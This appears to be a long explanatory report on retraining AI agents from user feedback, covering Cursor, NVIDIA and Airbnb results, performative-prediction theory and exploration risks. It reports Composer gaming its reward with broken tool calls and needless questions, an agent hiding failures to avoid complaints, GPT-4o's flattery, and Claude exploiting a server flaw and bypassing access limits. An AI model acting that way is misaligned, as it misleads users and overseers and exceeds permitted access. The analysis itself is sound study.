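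Suppose Composer rewrites a whole file in 20% of sessions, often when a small edit would do, and users object. One update cuts this to 5%. If Cursor trained again on the same logs, which still show the old behaviour, the next update would push the rate down further, and Composer might refuse to rewrite files that needed it. Fresh logs would include the cases where users were happy with a rewrite. Jackson and colleagues give a similar reason for avoiding old data, which they say raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

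Developers can partly correct for old data by giving more weight to actions that the new version is more likely to take. This works badly for long tasks. If a run has 50 actions and each is 5% more likely under the new version, the whole run would count about 11 times as much as before, so a few runs could dominate the update.

Some delay is tolerable. In Cursor's simulated training, the model keeps changing while earlier practice sessions are still running. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided part of the infrastructure, told Sequoia Capital that the resulting loss is small compared with the loss from leaving processors idle. With live users, the delay also depends on how long people take to react. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Cursor expects this to change as agents work for hours in the background. A shopping assistant would wait even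 longer if the best signal is whether the right parcel arrives. If delivery takes three days, a developer releasing a version every five hours would release 14 more before getting the first result.

Cursor measured the effect of its live training on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
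| Latency | −10.3% |

These improvements are small but could still matter for a product with so many users. If the percentages are relative and users had complained after 20 of every 100 responses, they would now complain after about 19.4. A test would need more than 60,000 responses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small. Cursor may well have had that many, but Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the length of the test or a margin of error.

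The measures also resemble what Cursor trained on, since the reward comes from users' responses and partly from the edits. The *SWE-chat* results suggest that surviving code isn't always better, so the rise in surviving edits is weak evidence of an improvement. The fall in complaints adds some support, although users may also complain less because the agent responds faster. Cursor had to repair its reward after Composer learned to exploit it.

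### Later Cursor models

Composer 2 followed in March 2026 and scored 61.3% on CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineering work, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5. This improvement is much bigger than the one measured in the live test, but the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) credits the model's performance to further training on code and large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, so it isn't evidence for the live loop.

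Use of the earlier models influenced Composer 2 in another way, by helping Cursor choose the open model on which to build it. Cursor looked for moments when previous versions had needed to read a library's source code or search the web to complete a task, and turned these gaps in knowledge into test questions for comparing open models. This use of failure data requires no training.

For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor created 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. It also began correcting individual mistakes within long runs. An error such as calling a tool that doesn't exist barely shows in the final result of a run that may include hundreds of other calls. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the training system inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and checks how the hint changes the model's probabilities.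 It then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint. Kleine Buening and colleagues used users' next messages for much the same purpose.

Cursor now also searches for Composer's weak areas as part of its feedback loop. According to AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, the company sorts users' ratings and comments into types of weakness. It uses these, along with A/B tests between versions, to design harder tests and training tasks. Robinson gave no figures for how much this improved Composer.

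*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an independent index of coding agents, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65, both at high reasoning settings. The index measures the finished agent's overall ability, so the score doesn't show how much of that ability came from users' feedback.

The same problem applies to Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI. *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, covering many kinds of user interaction with code and software tools. But Cursor published only benchmark scores, with no comparison to a model trained without this data. It also left CursorBench out of the main results because the training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of the code behind the test.

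### NVIDIA's employee assistant

NVIDIA used a process much closer to the one Jiang and colleagues proposed. Its internal assistant, NVInfo AI, answers employees' questions about subjects such as benefits, company policy and the cafeteria menu. A "router" model first sends each question to one of seven specialised components. Another model rephrases the question to improve the search for relevant documents.

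In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) collected 495 thumbs-down and 729 thumbs-up ratings in the three months after the assistant's release. More than 30,000 employees had access to it, but only about 800 used it each week, and they asked about 2,000 different questions a week. At that rate, people rated roughly 5% of questions.

The researchers then looked for the part of the system that had caused each failure. They attributed 26 complaints to the router. For instance, one employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has and got no answer because the router had sent the question to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policy. They estimated that poor rephrasing caused another 3.2% of complaints. In one case, the assistant expanded "RESS planning team" to "Resource Planning team", although RESS stands for Real Estate and Site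 Services.

To repair the router, the researchers combined 729 existing examples with 32 corrected ones. The corrected examples came from 140 questions that a model judge had flagged as misrouted, only 32 of which had been misrouted. After removing duplicates, the researchers used 60% of the examples for training and 40% for testing.

| Router | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Original, Llama 3.1 70B | 96% | 0.26 seconds |
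| Llama 3.1 8B, without training | 14% | 0.08 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with better instructions | 86% | 0.08 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retrained | 96% | 0.08 seconds |

The retrained router was no more accurate overall than the one it replaced, but it used a much smaller and cheaper model. Without training, that model did no better than choosing among the seven components at random. Most of the training examples were not corrections, so the result mainly shows that a small model can learn to imitate a larger one on a narrow task.

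For rephrasing, the researchers read 250 of the complaints, found ten candidates and chose four. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B used these four as a pattern to generate 5,000 synthetic examples. The retrained 8B model scored 77.5% on the 10% of these examples set aside for testing, compared with 73.8% for the original 70B model, and response time fell from 1.9 to 1.1 seconds.

The improvement in accuracy amounts to fewer than 20 extra correct answers on about 500 test questions, which could be due to chance. The test questions also came from the same four examples as the training questions, so they are a weak test of how well the model rephrases employees' real questions.

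Together, the two repairs would cut only about one second from the assistant's response time of about 12 seconds, if each model runs once per question. Perfect repairs of both problems would have removed only about one complaint in twelve, and Shukla and colleagues left the other 91.5% of complaints for later work. They don't report whether the share of thumbs-down ratings fell after the new models went into use.

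A live test might not have settled the matter anyway. With 2,000 questions a week, NVIDIA would need more than a year to detect a drop in complaints as small as the one in the Composer example. Small products therefore have to rely more on held-out tests, which must use real questions.

### Airbnb's customer-support staff

Airbnb asked its customer-support staff for more detailed feedback. In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, the "agent" is the human support worker, who receives two suggested replies from an AI system while helping a customer. The worker records four things:

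- which reply is better, and by how much
- whether they will use it, and why
- whether the documents behind the reply were relevant
- what information was missing

Forty workers each did this for about 11 cases a day, more than 5,000 in total, and remained about as productive as colleagues who didn't take part. The last question is especially useful for finding weaknesses. For example, a worker who had to look up a refund policy can name the document the system failed to find.

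Airbnb's new process produced an updated model in weeks. The earlier one, which used spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool away from live work, took three months. Reviewers also found fewer contradictions between the labels and what the workers had told customers. Agreement rose from 63.5% to 83.2% for the preferred reply, from 72.1% to 77.5% for the decision to use it, and from 43.6% to 92.3% for the relevance of documents.

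In a second experiment, workers used the new tool on about 2,000 cases, labelling some immediately and others after the conversation. The timing made almost no difference to the first three kinds of label, but agreement on reports of missing information rose from 63.9% to 76.5% when workers labelled immediately. The earlier improvements therefore probably came from the tool, or from having the person who handled a case also label it, rather than from labelling during live work. When a person takes over from a shopping assistant, the developer could ask them only what information the agent lacked, and leave most other questions until after the task.

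Zhao and colleagues then trained models on each kind of data and tested them on later cases from the live system.

| Measure | Original models | Trained on offline labels | Trained on live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the top 8 documents that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
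| Overlap with documents cited by people | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of the reply | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The offline labels alone provided about 40% to 70% of each gain. The rest may be due to filtering rather than the live setting. A model checked the live labels for inconsistencies and removed 14.3% of the examples for document search and 34.5% of those for writing replies. Without this filter, the scores for document search and citations dropped to exactly those of the models trained on offline labels. The test cases also came from the live system, which may have favoured models trained on its data.

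People preferred the new system's reply in 60% of comparisons and the original's in 33%. Support staff also used the new system's suggestions 4.5% more often. These results are better signs of practical value than the helpfulness score, which other models assigned.

Training a model on replies that workers both preferred and decided to use balanced helpfulness and citation scores better than training on preference alone. Training on clearly preferred replies raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. Keeping only the preferred replies that workers had also decided to use raised helpfulness less, to 0.718, but increased the citation score to 0.137.

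The benefit also depended on how capable the model already was. The same data raised helpfulness from 0.373 to 0.636 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 0.632 to 0.644 for a 70-billion-parameter one. A developer who starts with a strong model can't count on gains as large as those reported for a weak one.

### How do the systems compare?

| System | Signal | Volume | What changed | Comparison | Main result |
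|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa (2019) | Rephrased, interrupted and abandoned requests | Three months of logs from millions of customers | A list of rewrites | Live A/B test | Over 30% fewer defects on rewritten requests |
| Cursor Tab (2025) | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Over 400 million requests a day | The suggestion model | Previous model | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate |
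| Cursor Composer (2026) | Users' responses to the agent's work | Billions of tokens per cycle | The agent's model | Live A/B test | 2.28% more edits kept, 3.13% fewer complaints |
| NVIDIA's assistant (2025) | Thumbs-down ratings | 495 in three months | Two component models | Larger models, on held-out examples | Same routing accuracy, 3.7 points on rephrasing, lower cost |
| Airbnb's support system (2025) | Labels from staff | More than 5,000 cases | Search, ranking and reply models | Original and offline-trained models | Helpfulness up from 0.658 to 0.713 |

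The sizes of these results aren't comparable. Alexa's 30% applies to requests for which the system had already found a better wording, while Composer's figures presumably average over all kinds of tasks, including those it already did well.

The evidence that real users benefited is strongest for Alexa and Composer, because their live A/B tests compared versions under the same conditions. Airbnb's comparison with offline labels uses a different control, which helps separate the effect of new data from the effect of how people collected it. NVIDIA's tests compared models on the same questions but didn't measure effects on users. Tab's figures compare a new model with an old one, and other changes could have contributed to the difference.

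Only NVIDIA started by selecting failures and looking for their causes. Tab and Composer learned from both successes and failures, and Airbnb's staff labelled the cases that came to them. Alexa searched all its traffic but changed only requests that seemed likely to fail. The strongest live evidence therefore supports learning from ordinary use in general. It is weak evidence on whether a developer gains more by concentrating on weak areas, and the controlled experiments by Kim and colleagues are better evidence on that question. Xiaomi's phone agent learns from selected production failures, but its developers haven't published a comparison with a version trained without them.

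### What would an unsuccessful loop leave unpublished?

Every gain in the table was reported by the company that built the system. NVIDIA also sells the software it used for the repairs, and Cursor's results help advertise its editor. The figures may still be accurate, but a company whose retraining achieved nothing has little reason to write about it, so published results probably overstate what a typical developer should expect.

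An unsuccessful loop would produce versions that failed their regression tests, A/B tests with no clear winner, and demonstrations that cost money but fixed nothing. Outsiders rarely see these results. Meta's recording of its employees became widely known because staff objected to it, not because the company reported how much the data had helped its models.

A report on a successful version can be misleading if it leaves out the versions that failed, even if every number in it is correct. A developer who produces a new version every five hours has about 34 candidates a week. If none were really better than the current version, an ordinary significance test on each would still show about one significant improvement a week. Small gains can also fail to add up, because one version may undo part of what the last one achieved.

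A developer could measure the total effect of its updates by keeping a small random group of users on the original version for several months and comparing their complaints, corrections and completed tasks with those of users who get the updates. None of the four companies has reported such a comparison for its loop. If the developer also published how many versions it had tested and rejected, others could judge how often a retraining cycle succeeds.

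## Why can an agent that learns from its own use stop improving?

A retraining loop can improve an agent for months and then stall while the agent still does many tasks badly. One cause is the bootstrap problem mentioned at the start, in which the agent's own behaviour shapes its training data. Jiang and colleagues illustrate it with their virtual assistant. The assistant learns to shop on the web and happens to find good deals on Amazon, so it goes there more often. The developer records more Amazon pages for the training simulator, and the assistant gets better at using them. Its success strengthens its preference for Amazon until it never visits another shop, even though some may have much better deals.

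Each round of retraining improves the assistant on the tasks in its data, so the usual tests don't show that it has stopped improving on other tasks. Lenders face a similar difficulty, known as one-sided learning. A bank sees repayments only from people it lent to, so it never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid.

### What the assistant never finds out

Suppose the assistant can buy from two shops. At first it completes 55% of orders at shop A and 50% at shop B, so it sends nearly everything to A. After several rounds of retraining, it sends all of its 10,000 weekly orders to A and completes 80% of them. It would still complete only 50% at B, where it has had no practice. But B's website is easier to use, and with enough training the assistant would complete 95% of orders there.

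To find this out, the developer could send 5% of tasks to B. Without those tasks, it would never have the data to train the assistant to use B. Of the 500 tasks sent each week, 250 would fail instead of 100, adding 150 failures a week. If the assistant took ten weeks to learn to use B, the trial would cause at most 1,500 extra failures. Moving all tasks to B would then cut weekly failures from 2,000 to 500, which would make up for the extra failures in one week.

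The developer needs to know how good the assistant could become at shop B, and can find out only by training it. A quick comparison of the shops would show only how well it does now, which is 80% for A and 50% for B. Many standard methods of trying out options would also move traffic away from B, because they favour whatever works best at the moment.

The developer can't be sure in advance that B will work. But if success would prevent 1,500 failures a week for the other 40 weeks of the year, or 60,000 in total, the trial is worthwhile on average as long as its chance of success is above 2.5%. The trial is harder to justify for a small product. An assistant with 100 tasks a week would gather only five examples a week from B, and would need almost 20 years to collect as many as the larger one collects in ten weeks.

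### When retraining no longer changes the model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed the mathematics of this problem in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be the model's weights and D(θ) the data that result from using that model. Retraining chooses the weights with the lowest expected loss ℓ on data from the previous version:

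$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right].$$

A model is stable if retraining on its own data returns the same weights. The stable model and the best model satisfy different equations:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right], \qquad \theta_{\text{best}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right].$$

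The first equation evaluates every alternative on the data the stable model produces, while the second evaluates each alternative on the data that alternative would produce. An assistant that uses only shop A can be stable, because no other weights would do better on A's pages. An assistant trained at shop B would fail less often on its own orders, but retraining on data from A never compares the two failure rates.

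Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model forecasts the chance of heads as ½ + θX. The true chance is ½ + μX + εθX, so it depends partly on the forecast. The stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged, has θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the best model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable θ is 0.25 and the best is about 0.33.

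When X is +1, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads and the coin lands heads 75% of the time, so its data give no reason to change the forecast. The best model forecasts 83% when the true chance is about 77%. Its forecasts are less accurate, but they push the coin further from 50:50, which makes it easier to predict. Its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model.

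### Does repeated retraining settle down?

Suppose the assistant shows θ alternatives with each product, and after each round the developer retrains it by setting θ to the average number that users ask for. Users who see more alternatives come to expect more, so they ask for 1 + 0.5θ on average. If θ starts at 0, retraining raises it to 1, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and it keeps getting closer to 2. At 2, users ask for the number they already get, so retraining changes nothing. If each extra alternative made users ask for 1.5 more instead of 0.5, θ would rise to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keep growing.

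Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the weights change by one unit, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. With a squared-error loss, γ and β are equal in the example above, so ε must be below 1. When ε is 0.5, the distance halves each round, and when it is 1.5, the condition fails.

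The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that nothing guarantees convergence if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts ½ or more, and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever. A very popular assistant might similarly alternate between two shops if it sent everyone to the one with faster delivery, overloaded it, and then sent everyone to the other.

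When the condition holds, the stable point is within 2Lε/γ of the best model, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. This is reassuring for a developer whose model only mildly affects its data. But the theorem doesn't cover the two shops, because it allows only one stable point, and using only A and using only B can both be stable. Like DAgger's guarantee, it also requires a simpler loss than large neural networks have.

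Perdomo and colleagues regard stability as desirable because a stable model no longer needs retraining. Jiang and colleagues argue that an agent meant to keep acquiring skills should avoid stability, though they acknowledge that the best possible model is also a fixed point. If an assistant already did every task as well as possible, retraining would rightly leave it unchanged. (Retraining can change the best model in other performative problems, such as the coin example, where one round would move it from 0.33 to 0.27.) Stability is therefore harmful only in a *premature equilibrium*, where retraining no longer changes the model even though better behaviour is possible.

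### When users stop bringing the tasks that fail

Users can narrow the training data even if the agent never avoids a website. Someone whose flight booking fails twice will probably book the next one without the agent. In the invented table of websites from earlier, the agent fails at 450 of 1,500 airline tasks a week, and training could fix 270 of those failures. Suppose users stop giving the agent four fifths of their airline tasks. It then fails at 90, of which training could fix 54. Airlines drop from first to second in fixable failures, behind government forms with 77. Although the agent hasn't improved, its overall failure rate also falls, from 13.8% to 10.9%.

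Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled what happens when badly served users leave altogether. The number of users in group *k* changes from one round to the next as follows:

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k,$$

where R is the group's average loss, ν is the share of users who stay at that level of loss, and b is the number of new users. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups try the assistant every month, and the share who leave equals the failure rate. A group with a 10% failure rate will settle at 10,000 users, and a group with a 50% failure rate at 2,000. The second group makes up half of the newcomers but only a sixth of the users who supply data.

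This can happen even when the groups start out equal. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups of 1,000 users began with similarly high accuracy. Random fluctuations left one group with slightly fewer users, so retraining favoured the larger group, and more users left the smaller one. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from the smaller group, and the model performed badly for it.

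A compromise between groups can also be unstable. Suppose half of the users want the cheapest delivery and half want the fastest, and the assistant must strike one balance for everyone. Hashimoto and colleagues analysed a simple version of this choice, in which users become much less likely to stay the further the result is from what they want. The halfway point treated both groups equally, but any small imbalance eventually moved the model away from it. The only other fixed points gave one group exactly what it wanted. An assistant that can learn each user's preference avoids this problem.

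One proposed remedy is to train for the worst case instead of the average by giving more weight to examples with high loss. This protects a badly served group even if the developer doesn't know who belongs to it. The developer only has to assume a minimum size for the smallest group. In a test with paid online workers who used a text-autocomplete tool, the method raised the satisfaction of minority users. But like extra weight for beginners' complaints, it can't help a group that has left no data, and it would also emphasise failures that no training can fix.

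Developers can watch for this problem by tracking the number of requests of each type alongside the failure rates. If airline requests fall sharply, developers can ask former users why they stopped and keep testing the agent on the airline tasks people used to bring.

### Can users and models reinforce each other's beliefs?

Users who stay may also change what they ask for. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a language model and its users learn from each other, and the developer trains the next version on what the users then write. It defines lock-in as a state in which one set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent, and alternatives fade.

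In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI system gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI system's belief a weight λ₂, where 1 would mean trusting it as much as their own. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1.$$

With 100 people and weights of 0.2, the left side is 4, so the group locks in an error. With weights of 0.05, it is 0.25, and everyone eventually finds the truth. The errors come from counting the same evidence twice. For example, a user repeats the assistant's claim that shop A is the cheapest, and the developer treats the user's remark as independent confirmation. If trust stays the same, the condition is easy to meet with many users, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each source less weight as a group grows.

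They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions on four controversial topics. These simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority, played by the same model, that had read all their opinions. Their views converged over 200 rounds, usually near one end of the scale. They may have agreed more readily than real people would, because they were all played by the same model.

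The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards after each of three model updates. But among GPT-3.5 users, diversity rose over the whole period. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage and can't say why the drops occurred.

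The study is about opinions, so it can't show whether people also narrow the tasks they give an agent. But it gives developers a reason not to treat users' later requests as independent evidence of what people want. For example, if the assistant has recommended shop A for a year, many users will ask for shop A by name.

### Repeated deployment that improved a model

Learning from its own outputs doesn't always stop a model from improving. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) simulates a model whose users share only its correct answers. Qwen3 4B attempted 1,000 tasks in Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, and a program checked the solutions. Each new generation was trained on the correct solutions from all earlier generations, with only the shortest kept for each task. For comparison, another series of models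 was trained on all outputs, right or wrong.

| Generation | Tasks solved, training on selected outputs | Tasks solved, training on all outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 109.6 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 132.0 | 82.0 |
| 3 | 148.6 | 84.3 |
| 4 | 142.0 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 154.0 | 79.3 |

Selection made a large difference, even though it left the fifth generation only 356 outputs to train on, compared with 4,017 without it. The model also learned to find longer plans, going from mostly plans of up to 20 steps in the original to many of up to 35 in the fifth generation. Success rose about fivefold in a second domain, planning for Mars rovers, and nearly tripled in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

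This is good evidence that a model can build on its own successes, but the experiment removed the conditions that stop the shopping assistant from improving. Every generation attempted the same 1,000 tasks, so neither the model nor its users could drop the hard ones. The program also checked every answer correctly, whereas real users overlook mistakes. Corrêa and colleagues tested the models on the tasks used for training, so some of the gain may not carry over to new puzzles.

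Progress also slowed after the third generation, with about 85% of the Blocksworld tasks still unsolved. A task that the model never solves adds nothing to the training data, so the loop may have been approaching a premature equilibrium. Further training, for up to ten generations, produced smaller gains but no sign of collapse.

Without an outside check, the results can be much worse. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes earlier research in which models trained for a long time on their own most common answers. They learned to ignore the question and produce a fixed template, because an answer that never changes always matches the most common one.

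### Has the agent finished learning, or is it stuck?

When an agent's scores stop rising, a developer can't tell from the scores alone whether it has reached its limit. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes an automated retraining system that treats a plateau as a possible fault in its tests. The system declares a plateau when no recent round's improvement, relative to the amount of new training data, has exceeded a set threshold. It then diagnoses the existing failures in finer detail, moves on to harder examples, and finally tries related tasks. It also records changes that didn't work to avoid repeating them.

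For the shopping assistant, finer diagnosis might show that most of the remaining failures at shop A involve returns. Harder examples might include orders with several delivery addresses. Only the last step, related tasks, would take the assistant to shop B, so a developer who stopped after the first two steps could still miss the best opportunity.

The developer's rule for accepting new versions can also stop progress. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines loops that keep a new version only if it beats the current one. Suppose the current version would complete 80% of all possible tasks but scored 82% on a 500-task test by luck. Luck of that size is common with so few tasks. If the developer reuses that test, a new version with a true rate of 81% will probably score lower and be rejected, unless it gets lucky on the same tasks. The paper calls this possible mechanism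 lock-in, but its experiments don't isolate how much of any stagnation it causes.

Using fresh test tasks each time removes that obstacle, but a slightly worse version can still beat the current one by luck. If each new version were really half a point worse and one in five were accepted, the agent would lose 0.1 points a round on average, even though every accepted version had appeared to be an improvement. Such mistakes are rarer with larger tests and more common when more candidates are tried per round.

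### How can the developer get the agent out?

The simplest remedy is to have the agent act at random now and then, but this is a poor way to explore the web. If an assistant did 10,000 tasks a week, with 20 clicks each, and 1% of its clicks were random, it would make 2,000 random clicks a week. Hardly any would lead to a completed order at shop B, because an order takes many correct steps in a row. But if one random click in 50 bought something or submitted a form, the assistant would make 40 accidental purchases or submissions a week.

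It is better to randomise the choice of shop and let the assistant do its best once it gets there. If an order at B fails, the assistant can try A. Of the 500 tasks sent to B, 250 would fail there, but retrying them at A, with its 80% success rate, would leave only 50 failures. That is fewer than the 100 expected if all 500 had gone straight to A. The assistant has to notice the failure, though, and must not leave a wrong order at B. The benefit would be smaller if the same orders were difficult at both shops.

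Some methods look for unfamiliar or uncertain situations instead of choosing at random. *Learning to Adapt* (2026) trains a web agent to predict what each action will do and to favour actions whose results it can't yet predict well. Clicking on a product, for instance, teaches the agent little once it knows what a product page looks like. The agent's success rate and the variety of pages it reached both rose over several rounds of exploration. As with learning potential, though, random content such as rotating advertisements can mislead this method.

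The assistant's uncertainty may also be a poor indicator of its weaknesses at shop B. It could correctly predict what B's pages will do and still choose products badly there, or it could be confident and wrong. The developer therefore also needs some exploration that doesn't depend on the model's own estimates, such as giving each major shop a fixed share of tasks.

The reward can also encourage variety. According to *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, earlier researchers found that rewarding each attempt separately pushes a model towards cautious, similar actions. One alternative is to reward a group of attempts if any of them succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, eight attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. Eight identical attempts would still have only a 20% chance, so this reward favours trying different approaches. It suits practice in a simulator,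 where failed attempts do little harm, better than work for customers, who want their order to be right the first time.

Jiang and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which one policy explores and a second learns from the data it collects. A developer could let the exploring agent practise on test accounts while customers use the main agent. This protects customers from most failures, but the developer has to choose realistic tasks for the exploring agent and pay for its orders.

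Offline collection avoids failed customer orders. The developer could pay experts to record 500 purchases at B, and the assistant's preference for A would not affect the data. But somebody has to think of B first. Broad outside data, such as the 150,000 websites in the study by Trabucco and colleagues, can help with shops that nobody thought of. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* can download public datasets when it finds a gap. A stronger outside model can also serve as a teacher. CUA-Master improved only a little when each version instead annotated data for the next.

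### The risks of exploring live websites

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes OpenWebVoyager, a web agent that explored live websites and improved its policy over several rounds by learning from its best trajectories. But an agent's mistakes on a live site can affect people who never agreed to take part.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action by its model Claude:

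- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It still cut off internet access for all its evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents (Europa Press, *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA*, 2026).

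Claude wasn't exploring to collect training data in these cases, so they don't show how often an exploring agent would do such things. But a bonus for reaching unfamiliar pages could make such behavior more likely, since getting around a restriction is one way to reach new pages. The 150 extra failures a week in the two-shop example include only failed orders for the assistant's own users, not the harm to a website's owner or to whoever has to deal with a false form.

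A developer can reduce the risk by limiting what the agent may do while it explores. The agent could read pages, compare products and fill a basket at shops that allow automated visitors, but not submit anything. The software around the agent should enforce these limits, because it may find a way around an instruction. With these limits, an assistant could still practise on most of shop B's website, including a delivery calendar that appears before payment. It couldn't learn to place or cancel an order there, so the developer would need people to demonstrate those steps.

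## How can training on user signals make the agent worse?

An agent can also get worse at its job while its scores keep rising. This problem, known as reward hacking, happens when training improves the agent's score on the failure proxy without improving what the proxy was meant to measure.

Take the earlier example in which 1,000 of 10,000 interactions go badly, and users complain about 60% of the failures and 10% of the successes. With *N* interactions and the same symbols as before,

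$$\text{complaints} = N\,[\,s\,b + f\,(1-b)\,],$$

which comes to 1,500. If training halves the share of failures, *b*, complaints fall to 1,250. Suppose training instead halves *s*, the share of failures that users complain about, because the assistant has learned to report every order as a success. Complaints then fall to 1,200, although all 1,000 failures remain. A developer who rewarded the assistant for avoiding complaints would be giving it a slightly higher reward for hiding failures than for fixing half of them.

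Checking the proxy before training doesn't rule this out, because the developer can only measure how well complaints track failures in an agent that hasn't yet learned to avoid complaints.

### Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards during its live training. One was to issue broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer needs tool calls to read files or run commands, and Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so those examples never received a negative reward.

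Part of the reward also came from the edits Composer made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

The rewards in this table are invented. A success earns +1 and a failure −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of completing the task.

| What the agent does | Expected reward at first | After a repair |
|---|---|---|
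| Attempts the task | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Issues a broken tool call | 0 | −1 |
| Asks a needless question | 0 | −0.7 |
| Asks a question that raises its chance of success to 90% | 0 | +0.7 |

At first, the agent does better by avoiding the task whenever its chance of success is below 50%. Discarding an example has a similar effect to giving it a reward of zero. Each failed attempt makes genuine attempts less likely, but nothing discourages broken calls, so broken calls take up a growing share of the agent's behaviour.

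Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the company noticed it. Monitoring revealed the second problem, which would have made Composer edit far less often. Cursor changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate but hasn't published the new formula. The table shows one possible fix, which scores a question by the task's eventual outcome, minus 0.1 for inconveniencing the user. Penalising all questions equally would teach the agent to guess when a request is ambiguous.

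Cursor's Tab model also gets a reward of zero for showing nothing. This works as intended because a programmer loses little when Tab withholds a doubtful suggestion, whereas an agent that does nothing when asked to fix a bug leaves the bug unfixed.

### OpenAI's flattering update

Users may like an answer that is bad for them, whereas they have no reason to like a broken tool call. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

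OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

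OpenAI's offline test results generally looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

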